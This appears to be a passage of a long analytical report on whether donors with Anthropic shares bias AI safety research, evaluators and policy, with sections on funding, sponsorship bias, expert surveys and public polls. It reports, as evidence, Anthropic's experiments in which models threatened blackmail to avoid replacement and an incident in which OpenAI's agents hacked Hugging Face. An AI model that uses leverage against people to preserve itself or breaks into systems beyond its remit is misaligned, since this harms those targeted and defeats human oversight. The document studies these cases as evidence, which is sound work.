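Moskovitz promised in October 2023 that any returns from Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". He and Tuna still owned the shares then, so the public had to rely on his word. They transferred the stake to a non-profit in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to put any large return into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

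Forbes put the stake at about $500 million in mid-November 2025. It later said that the donated shares could be up to 0.8% of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. The lower figure may simply have been out of date. Investors valued Anthropic at about $62 billion in March 2025, and 0.8% of that is $500 million, but by November the company was worth several times as much. At later prices, the upper limit would be:

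0.8% × $965 billion = $7.7 billion (May 2026)

0.8% × $1.75 trillion = $14 billion (first day of trading)

The market value in the second line comes from the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). New shares issued since May would lower the $14 billion somewhat.

The transfer stops Moskovitz and Tuna from getting richer when Anthropic's shares rise. But they stood to gain during the four years before it, which included the first Horizon grant and most of the RAND gifts. They also still have influence if they can decide or advise on how the non-profit spends the money. Moskovitz said in September 2026 that the shares were "entirely in our foundation". But when The New York Times asked which non-profit held them, Levine declined to name it, according to an extract in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*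 (Jacobine, 2026). Naming it would let outsiders find out who controls the shares and where the proceeds go.

The grants were a poor way for Moskovitz to make money. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025. To recover that much through a $500 million stake in Anthropic, the grants would have had to raise the company's share price by about 70%. A much smaller rise would have been enough if the stake was already worth several billion dollars, but by then he could no longer keep the profit.

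His public comments don't fit the theory well either. On the day of the listing, The New York Times quoted him as saying that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. An investor trying to raise the share price would be unlikely to criticize the company that day. The newspaper also reported that he had once been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped to create it.

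### Is Anthropic's evaluator on its payroll?

Bass (2026), a Substack writer, made the boldest version of the charge on 14 September, in a post that drew nearly 5 million views within days. He was responding to Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators access to AI companies similar to that of employees. METR, the research group that had investigated the Hugging Face hack, was one of the likely evaluators. Bass argued that a loop connects it to Anthropic:

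1. Anthropic's shares rise, which enlarges Moskovitz's foundation.
2. The foundation's money supports METR, which evaluates Anthropic, and the Tarbell Center, which pays journalists to cover AI.
3. Alarming coverage makes Anthropic's models sound powerful and increases demand for evaluators.
4. Anthropic gains from the publicity and from new regulation, so its shares rise again.

Bass concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. Protos did not check the allegations. It reported that METR says it refuses money from AI companies but accepts substantial free use of their models. If METR is telling the truth, the payroll claim is wrong, but Bass could still be right that METR's donors get richer when Anthropic does.

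He also claimed that many of METR's funders would go under if Anthropic did. That is implausible for Moskovitz and Tuna. In late 2025, when Forbes still valued the Anthropic stake at only $500 million, they had about $11 billion of their own and another $10 billion in Good Ventures. Bass's claim that the shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio is harder to check, because the foundation's latest tax filing groups private investments into broad categories without naming Anthropic. If Good Ventures holds the stake alongside $10.1 billion of other assets, the stake would be about 43% of the total if it were worth $7.7 billion and 58% if it were worth $14 billion.

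METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. Testing Bass's theory requires knowing how much of that came from people or foundations that own Anthropic shares. Tallinn is a documented link between METR's funding and Anthropic shares, but the $775,000 he gave METR equals about 1% of the $71 million, too little to make METR depend on him.

METR's published work doesn't settle whether it is independent. METR recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. The Los Angeles Times presented this as support for Jacob Coxon's warnings, but an investor could read it as good news. A METR report that led Anthropic to delay a profitable model would be much better evidence of independence.

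The conflict also affects how people read criticism of Anthropic's rivals. Redwood Research, which worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). A group that depends on an Anthropic investor's philanthropy was therefore investigating OpenAI, Anthropic's largest competitor. Readers can check the investigation's technical findings, but OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Redwood would examine Anthropic as closely.

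### Do safety rules protect the biggest companies?

A commercial motive makes sense only if the policies would help Anthropic or OpenAI. The best argument that they would is based on fixed costs. Suppose complying with a law costs $5 million a year in lawyers, testing and paperwork, whatever a company's size. That is a quarter of revenue for a start-up that takes in $20 million, but only 0.05% for a company that takes in $10 billion. The larger company could support the law, easily afford to comply and face fewer competitors.

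Licensing could be worse, because a company without a licence can't operate at all. A start-up might run out of money while waiting for a decision, and officials might design their tests around the systems that established companies already sell. Deborah Raji told Bordelon that only "a subset of companies" could cope with a licensing regime and that it would entrench existing monopolies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian agreed that limits on who could work on "risky" AI would favour the companies already in the lead.

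Levine argued almost the opposite. He wrote that rules for the most advanced models would create costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources", and would therefore favour start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* added that many AI experts disputed this.

Levine and Raji were partly talking about different companies. Levine meant a start-up that builds an ordinary product and never comes near the threshold, while Raji was more concerned about a newcomer that wants to compete directly with OpenAI. A licence would not affect the start-up but might stop the newcomer. Training an advanced model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the newcomer would need a lot of money anyway, and delay or refusal would probably hurt it more than the paperwork would.

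The laws passed since then have mostly followed Levine's description. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. Only a few companies work on that scale. A covered developer with revenue below $500 million is exempt from the heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but must still publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents.

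New York's legislature originally wrote the RAISE Act to cover companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train advanced models. That would have included a newcomer with rich investors and no customers. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and the amended law uses California's $500 million revenue test instead. A newcomer can now raise billions of dollars and train a very large model before most of the duties apply, so on this point both laws favour newcomers over established companies.

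Neither law requires a licence, so neither tests Raji's prediction about licensing. But the amended RAISE Act weakens Sacks's charge of regulatory capture for the same reason that SB 53 does.

Competition among the largest companies offers a better argument for a commercial motive. Anthropic first published a safety policy in 2023, so SB 53 probably required fewer changes from it than from a rival without one. An industry-wide slowdown could also preserve the lead of the companies already ahead. Amodei might call for a slowdown because he fears the technology, but it could help Anthropic too. However, a strict slowdown would delay the products investors were counting on when they valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars.

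Other companies' behaviour is mixed evidence. People tied to OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, which opposes the kind of rules that supposedly protect big AI companies. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups, so its opposition fits Raji's theory, but OpenAI's links to the group fit it much less well.

### When Anthropic's staff become the donors

Anthropic's seven founders have all promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The value of that promise roughly tripled in nine months:

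| Date | Basis | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Valuation of $380 billion | about $38 billion |
| October 2026 | Latest private share price | nearly $80 billion |
| November 2026 | Price at the stock market listing | $112 billion |

The first estimate comes from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the middle one from Sataua's (2026) *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, and the last from KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Sataua also notes that Anthropic's stock market filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. If the founders keep the pledge, each will have about $4 billion left, so they will still have a personal interest in the share price.

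Anthropic's 5,300 employees stand to profit along with its founders. They hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* cites a finding that more than 60 current and former employees have signed a pledge to give away at least 10% of their income. That is a small share of the workforce, though others may give without signing the pledge.

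Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Gizmodo repeats an estimate of $15 billion a year in extra donations from Anthropic alone, across all causes. If 4% of that went to AI safety, the field would get $600 million a year from it, more than the $554 million that the *Funder bulletin* lists for the whole field in 2025. Anthropic's staff could then give more to the field than Moskovitz and Tuna did that year.

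Some of the likely recipients check Anthropic's work. In February 2026, the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. The new version calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviewing. METR's refusal of money from AI companies wouldn't necessarily cover donations from their employees.

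Some of the sharpest criticism has come from effective altruists. One wrote on the movement's forum that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suited their interests. Others worry that Anthropic's employees could weaken the groups most willing to oppose the company, even if the donors were sincere and nobody directed them. If hundreds of employees each fund the groups they find most reasonable, they argue, organisations that help Anthropic to improve its safety tests will grow, while those that want it to stop training new models will not.

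Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says this has already happened. She accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A grant-maker can reject an applicant for many other reasons, and Moskovitz's $480,000 for PauseAI Global, a separate organisation with similar aims, is evidence against a rule that excludes such groups. But that amount is less than a seventieth of Redwood's $36 million.

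The movement's defenders can point out that these donations would be much safer than Bankman-Fried's, because Anthropic sells a real product and its employees earned their shares legally. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that recipients wouldn't have to return the money even if the company later collapsed. But recipients could still become dependent on the money, and organisations that expand because Anthropic's shares are valuable will have to shrink if the price falls.

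Some journalists who cover these conflicts of interest have them too. Coefficient Giving is the primary funder of Transformer, whose publisher, Tarbell, has also received money from Longview Philanthropy and from Kaufman. Both Coefficient Giving and Longview could advise Anthropic's new donors. Transformer disclosed these payments in its article and printed Elmore's accusation against its funder, which is some evidence of independence.

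Donors could reduce the conflict by selling their Anthropic shares before they fund an evaluator, because a fund that keeps the shares has more to spend if a favourable safety review raises their price. Donors also sometimes keep control of shares they give away. According to Financial Express, Dario Amodei can vote about 4.6 million Anthropic shares that belong to donor-advised funds. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so evaluators still have a few months to decide whether to accept the money.

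## What can a funding record say about whether an argument is true?

Warnings about AI could be true even if donors with shares in Anthropic had paid for every one of them. A man who sells fire extinguishers has an obvious interest in telling you that your kitchen is on fire, but you find out whether it is by looking in the kitchen. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from, instead of by the reasons for it, the genetic fallacy.

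The writer C. S. Lewis described a common version of this mistake in 1941 and called it Bulverism, after an imaginary inventor named Ezekiel Bulver. A Bulverist assumes that his opponent is wrong and goes straight on to explain how the opponent came to hold that belief. Trump and his allies argued much like this in September 2026, when he called the danger from AI a hoax and they attributed fear of it to effective altruism. People who believe in the danger can make the same mistake by assuming that sceptics are wrong and attributing their views to their investments.

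Motives matter more when we have to take someone's word. Few people can inspect an AI system or reconstruct a cyberattack, so most people, whether or not they fear AI, rely on what someone else tells them. They need to know whether that person would have said the same thing if it were false.

### Discounting a paid witness

Some invented numbers show how large the discount should be. Imagine 100 worlds that look alike to us, and suppose that AI is a serious danger in 10 of them. Before hearing from anyone, a reader should put the risk at 10%. An honest but fallible expert then examines the evidence. He gives a warning in 80% of the dangerous worlds and 40% of the safe ones, which makes 8 correct warnings and 36 false alarms. If he gives a warning, the chance that the danger is real is:

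8 ÷ (8 + 36) = 18%

Now suppose the expert would lose his grant if he didn't give a warning, and so gives one in all 100 worlds. The reader learns nothing from it, and the estimate stays at 10%. Usually we don't know whether money decided what an expert said. If there is an even chance that it did, the estimate falls between 10% and the earlier estimate.

| Expert | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Estimate after a warning |
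|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 40% | 18% |
| Even chance that money decides | 90% | 70% | 12.5% |
| Would warn either way | 100% | 100% | 10% |

If a reader put the chance of a danger at 10% before hearing an expert's warning, learning that the expert was paid is no reason to go below 10%. Discounting the expert removes the support his warning seemed to give, but adds no evidence against the danger, so a reader who drops to 2% has made a mistake. The warning would count against the danger only if it were more likely when the danger isn't real than when it is. That could happen if donors had turned to paid experts because unpaid ones had looked and found nothing, but a critic would need more than a list of grants to show this.

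A shared funder also matters when several experts agree. Warnings from three independent experts would raise the estimate from 10% to 47%. If two of them are only repeating the third, it rises to 18%, the same as for one expert. One couple has supplied most of the money that independent AI safety organisations could apply for, so ten worried organisations may represent fewer than ten independent opinions.

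### What sponsors do to medical research

The best evidence on how money distorts research comes from medicine. Most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, and trials in the same field are often similar enough to compare, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, pooled such comparisons in its 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The review included 75 papers, covering more than 8,000 trials, that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

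Company-sponsored studies reported favourable results 27% more often than independent ones (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies reported favourable results, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones to do so. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 34% more often (risk ratio 1.34, interval 1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harmful side effects and couldn't tell whether sponsorship made a difference there.

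On the usual checks, the sponsored studies were as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random and better at blinding (hiding who got which treatment). But their written conclusions matched their own results less often. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, and her colleagues listed several parts of a study that a sponsor can influence, including its question, design and analysis, the choice of which results to publish, and the "spin" in the conclusions.

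*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found a similar pattern in newer research. When companies alone funded a trial, 92.1% of the results favoured their product, compared with 80.1% when others shared the cost. Bias may not explain all of that gap, since a company might choose to pay alone for trials of the products it is most confident about.

A reader can't tell from an average like 27% how far to discount a particular study. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent trials give favourable results for 70% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't. A favourable trial then raises the chance that a drug works from 50% to 70%. Now suppose sponsorship increases the number of favourable results by 27%. If all the extra results are for drugs that don't work, a favourable trial raises the chance only to 55%. If favourable results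 rise by 27% for both groups of drugs, a favourable trial still raises the chance to 70%.

These figures don't apply directly to AI safety. A drug company sells the product in the trial, while Open Philanthropy mostly had a belief at stake, apart from the Anthropic shares its founders held until 2025. The Cochrane reviewers compared companies with all other sponsors, which could include charities with strong beliefs, so they did not measure how a sponsor's beliefs affect results. Nobody appears to have made a similar count of AI safety papers by funder. It would be difficult because the papers have no common design and no clear favorable result to count, such as a drug beating a placebo.

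### Biased results and biased questions

The tobacco industry showed how a sponsor can mislead people without falsifying a result. In 1954 it set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research to pay independent scientists. By 1986 the council was boasting of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. The council's lawyers turned down proposals in which scientists acknowledged that nicotine was addictive, and looked for studies linking lung cancer to something other than smoking, such as keeping pet birds.

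*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) used this history to examine technology companies' funding of academics. Abdalla and Abdalla checked the published biographies of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and found 49 who had written at least one paper on the ethics of AI since 2015. Of the 33 whose funding they could establish, 19 (58%) had received money directly from a large technology company at some point. The share among all 49 could be anywhere from 39% to 71%, depending on the other 16.

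When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and graduate funding, the figure rose to 32 out of 33. A definition that includes almost everyone can't show who was influenced. They argued that professors who need grants will drift towards questions that companies like, even if nobody intends it, and they did not accuse anyone of dishonesty. The four leading universities they studied are also a poor guide to other universities.

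Their argument applies just as well to a philanthropist. Open Philanthropy gave RAND money specifically for "potential risks from advanced AI", and a researcher who wanted to study copyright would have had to look elsewhere for funding. When Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian criticised this network in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, they complained about which dangers got attention but did not identify a finding that a donor had altered. The evidence for a biased choice of questions is therefore much better than the evidence for biased results.

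In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues describe how such a bias could sustain itself. They examined online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a university society, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company and spends the evenings reading safety research on the movement's forums. By then the student may know hundreds of people who agree about the danger. Many of them got the idea from the same few books, so these experts are repeating one another, but the student could easily mistake this for independent agreement.

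Ahmed and her colleagues say that understanding this culture is "crucial to evaluating" its claims. Understanding it helps in judging how many separate opinions lie behind a consensus, but whether the consensus is right depends on other evidence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises the related worry that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities escaped some of academia's bad habits but may also have lost some of its strengths. Transformer published this criticism even though Transformer and much of the field depend on the same donor.

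A biased choice of questions can make a danger look bigger even if every published result is correct. Suppose that an AI model behaves badly in one kind of situation out of 20, and a team looking for trouble tries 50 kinds. The chance of finding at least one failure is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

The failure is real, and failing in one in 20 situations might be far too often for a system that runs a power station. But a reader who hears only about the failure can't tell this model from one that fails in half of all situations. The team can easily fix this by publishing how many situations it tried.

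The donors' supporters reply that somebody had to ask the question. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who was at first put off by the movement's interest in AI, told AFP that without its pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". He is probably exaggerating, since Hinton and Bengio would have been hard to ignore. But AI companies had little commercial reason to look for the worst dangers of their own products, so research without these donors would also have been biased.

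Open Philanthropy also offered $225,000 for essays that might change its views on how soon transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The contest succeeded a larger one that the Future Fund had announced before it collapsed. Open Philanthropy received 135 entries and chose the six winners itself. Holding the contest is a good sign about its intentions, but the donor still decided which criticism to reward.

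### Which evidence depends on the donors?

Donors' money could have influenced some of the support for AI risk more than the rest. This support includes arguments, such as the one the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell made in 2014 about machines with badly chosen goals. It also includes surveys, the best known of which is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), from AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley. Researchers have also run experiments, including Anthropic's tests of whether AI models would resort to blackmail. Since July 2026, the support has also included the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

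| Support | Who paid | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's argument | No safety donor at the time; Open Philanthropy later funded his research centre | Anyone can examine the steps, and Norbert Wiener made a similar argument in 1960 |
| AI Impacts' survey | Open Philanthropy | Partial: a forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy says it did not specifically fund |
| Anthropic's blackmail tests | Anthropic | Other laboratories can rerun the published code |
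| Hugging Face hack | OpenAI, which admitted its agents' part | Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the hack too |

Russell argues that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A machine told to make one number as large as possible may push whatever that number leaves out to an extreme. For example, a scheduling program that optimizes only delivery times will give drivers no rest unless someone includes rest in the goal. Readers can check this reasoning for themselves. But they can't tell from the argument alone whether future AI systems will pursue goals this single-mindedly, or whether people could stop them, because those are questions about technology.

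### Who paid for the survey of AI researchers?

A donor's influence would matter most in a survey, because a survey consists entirely of people's opinions. By July 2022 AI Impacts had received more than $950,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. Open Philanthropy then recommended $345,000 for AI Impacts' expert survey. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* dates that award to August 2023, two months before the invitations went out. In their paper, Grace and colleagues thank Jaan Tallinn, and Alexander Berger and Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy, for their help.

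A survey went to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, or 15% of those it reached. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in 2025, answers the charge that the survey was designed to please its funders. Its author, who has led the survey since it began, argues that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to flatter anyone. This is less reassuring than she intends, because it has been easy to find mainly among donors who already worry about AI. Her better point is that AI Impacts spent about $100,000 on $50 payments to respondents, so that people with no interest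 in the subject would also take part.

The answers are the best evidence that the survey's results can't be explained by worried researchers rushing to take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients couldn't have known that they would be asked about extinction. About 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of very intelligent machines. Among those who had barely thought about the subject, the median answer was still 5%.

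Grace and colleagues also published findings that their funders probably didn't welcome. More than half of respondents said that people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Slightly more wanted AI progress to speed up (38%) than to slow down (35%). The average probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome had fallen from 14% to 9% in a year. A team that wanted to please Open Philanthropy could have left out the questions that produced these results.

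A larger weakness of the survey, unrelated to money, is that people's probability estimates can depend heavily on how they are asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated AI's existential risk. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events gave answers nearly a million times lower than those who didn't. AI researchers are probably better with numbers, but a researcher who writes 5% may mean little more than "unlikely, but not absurd". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* lists the same problem among the known faults of expert surveys, and adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

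A 2022 tournament provides a partial check. The Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts debate people with a proven record of predicting world events. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3%, and the forecasters' was about 0.4%, well below AI Impacts' figures. The questions differed, since AI Impacts also counted outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. Open Philanthropy says it gave no money specifically for the tournament, but two months after the tournament ended, it recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later work. In 2023 it also awarded the write-up a $75,000 prize as a challenge to Open Philanthropy's own views.

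Two other surveys show that the results depend on which experts are asked and what they are asked about. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried. Reading that research may make experts more worried, or only those already worried may choose to read it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed, but a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction. Five risks stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards, including dangerous AI capabilities as well as unemployment and inequality, one of the harms that critics on the left accuse the donors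 of neglecting.

### Experiments and incidents

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave models from several companies access to an invented firm's email. The models could learn from it that an executive planned to replace them and that he was having an affair, and many threatened to expose him. Anthropic funded the work, and Tallinn and Moskovitz had helped fund Anthropic. But the researchers published their code and tested OpenAI's and Google's models too, so rivals could check the work and had a commercial reason to expose a mistake. The researchers also designed the scenario to encourage blackmail, so the experiment is good evidence that models can behave this way but poor evidence of how often they will.

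The evidence for the Hugging Face hack depends even less on the donors. OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain by admitting that its agents had broken into another company. Such an admission invites lawsuits and investigations as well as publicity, even if, as some critics think, AI companies exaggerate danger to make their products sound powerful. The two research groups that investigated the hack, METR and Redwood, have donors with ties to Anthropic. A reader who distrusts them can disregard their interpretation of the agents' behaviour and still accept that the agents broke in. A government inquiry with access to OpenAI's records would be a better check.

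The evidence that depends least on safety donors shows that AI agents can do serious damage that nobody asked for. It has much less bearing on whether AI could cause extinction. On that question, people still rely on arguments about systems that don't exist yet and on the opinions of experts, many of whom have done work funded by these donors.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI are the hardest to dismiss on financial grounds, because if money had shaped his opinion, it should have made him more reassuring. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, and he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics the next year. He also helped found Toronto's Vector Institute, which Abdalla and Abdalla say got about a third of its money from industry.

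Yoshua Bengio's institutions took money from the donors. Open Philanthropy awarded $2.4 million in 2017 to his Montreal institute, now called Mila, for research on the risks of advanced AI, with a share for colleagues at McGill University. LawZero, the non-profit he launched in 2025, named Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute among its first backers. But the dates don't suggest that the donors bought his opinion. Bengio has said he became seriously worried only in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, about six years after the first grant and two years before LawZero. He apparently expressed little public alarm in the years after the 2017 grant, and he already agreed with the donors when they backed LawZero.

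Open Philanthropy may have helped more people hear the two men, because it was funding the Center for AI Safety when the center published the extinction letter that both signed. Paying to spread an opinion affects how common it seems, though that is different from paying someone to hold it.

Even when there is no financial reason to doubt Hinton and Bengio, their word is limited evidence. They know a great deal about how AI learns, but Grace and colleagues warn that experts often forecast badly even in their own subject.

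### Sceptics on the payroll

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He has dismissed the fear of extinction from AI as nonsense, including during his years as Meta's chief AI scientist, while the company spent millions on lobbying. A reader who trusts Bengio less because of LawZero's donors should also trust LeCun less because of his Meta salary. But neither man's funding determines whether his arguments are true. LeCun's main argument is that language models lack the grasp of the physical world that human-level intelligence needs, and researchers can test that regardless of who employs him.

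Because Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, it would probably have opposed California's SB 1047 whether or not AI was dangerous, so its opposition is weak evidence about the danger. But anyone could use the bill's $100 million threshold to check the firm's claim that the bill would hurt start-ups.

Companies cite funding as a reason to doubt research when doing so helps them. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Google questioned a watchdog group's research about the company because Oracle, a competitor, had funded the group.

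Discounting the experts on only one side because of their funding can change an estimate greatly. If three independent experts warn of danger and three say there is none, and each warning doubles the odds of danger while each reassurance halves them, the earlier 10% estimate doesn't change. A reader who ignores the warnings but keeps the reassurances ends up at 1.4%, while one who ignores only the reassurances ends up at 47%. If all six experts would have said the same thing whether or not the danger was real, both readers should return to 10% and look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word.

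## Did the accusations change what the public and lawmakers think?

Few Americans can have turned against AI safety because of its links to effective altruism, since hardly any know what effective altruism is. In autumn 2023, YouGov reported that 22% of the 1,000 people it surveyed were familiar with it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, a reply by survey researchers in the movement, called this figure very unlikely. In their own October survey, about 16% said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 1% to 3% still counted as familiar with it after the researchers checked what they understood by the term. These levels were similar in May 2022, before FTX collapsed, so the collapse had not made the movement well known.

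Rethink Priorities, a research group that has received grants from Open Philanthropy, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. About 12% claimed to know of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to know of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. They estimated that 1% to 2% had actually heard of effective altruism. More people had heard of Bankman-Fried (20%) and FTX (16%), though both figures were slightly lower than in 2024.

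The FTX collapse seems to have hurt effective altruism's reputation among people who knew about both. Among the respondents who could clearly explain effective altruism's ideas, perhaps only 50 or 60 people, those who had heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who hadn't. People who follow financial scandals may also differ from others in many ways. At least 65% of those who knew of the movement still viewed it positively.

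Rethink Priorities also read a short description of effective altruism to people who had never heard of it. The description mentioned AI but not FTX or the donors, and 57% responded positively and 7% negatively. Republicans were less positive than Democrats (50% against 67%), and Republican support had fallen since 2024. Sacks's attacks can't explain that fall, because they began in the October after the survey.

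If every adult who knew of effective altruism in 2025 had switched from supporting AI rules to opposing them, national support would have fallen by at most two percentage points, which an ordinary poll could easily miss. The accusations could still have swayed people who didn't know the label, since a voter who hears that billionaires pay for warnings about AI may discount them. The campaign of September 2026 also probably introduced many more people to the movement. Singer, citing The Economist, wrote that October that the movement "enjoys majority support" among people familiar with its tenets, but he helped found it.

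### Polls on AI

Interest groups commission many political polls, and Jain (2026) warns in *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling* that these groups often slant the questions and withhold results they dislike, so the source of each poll matters. The earliest figures below come from a Rethink Priorities survey quoted in *Effective AI Outreach*, a forum post. Gold (2025) reported the Gallup result in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* without naming a sponsor. News organisations commissioned the two polls from autumn 2026, which were covered in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

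| Date | Pollster | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Is extinction caused by AI at least moderately likely? | 9% yes within 10 years, 22% within 50 |
| September 2025 | Gallup | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First, a London firm, for Politico; 2,064 adults online | Does AI pose at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity? | 63% yes |
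| 13–15 September 2026 | Same poll | Should AI development pause to reduce the risks? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| October 2026 | Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | Is there a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% yes |

The two 2026 figures on extinction are closer than they look. Politico's 63% includes 26% who saw only a "moderate" risk. The remaining 37% chose a stronger answer, and that share is close to Ipsos's 33%. The rise since 2023 is harder to judge, because calling a disaster "likely" is a stronger claim than calling it a risk.

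Forlini wrote that opposition to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism, and cited the 63%. But a single poll can't show a change, and Politico's pollsters conducted this one in the same few days that the Defense Department posted its slogan. The poll does show that a large majority already saw a risk when the campaign began.

Republicans may have moved apart from Democrats on AI. In November 2025, according to Gold, the Pew Research Center found that nearly identical shares of both parties were more concerned than excited about AI. By October 2026, 63% of Democrats but only 47% of Republicans told Ipsos that AI was bad for society, and Republicans were also much less likely to see a high risk of extinction (24% against 40%). This is roughly what we would expect if Trump had persuaded some of his supporters. But the two polls asked different questions,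 and Trump was also calling the danger a hoax, which could have influenced Republicans even if nobody had mentioned donors.

Too much else was happening for any of these polls to isolate the effect of the accusations. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two events. In 2026 AI agents hacked real companies, and fights over data centres spread across the country. Ipsos found that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% saw a high risk to many jobs, about twice as many as feared extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found the same order of concern, with warnings about jobs and children having the most potential to mobilise people and warnings about existential risk the least.

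Safety groups were also paying to change opinion. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects by online creators since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. If those projects worked, they could have hidden any damage the accusations did.

### How an experiment could settle it

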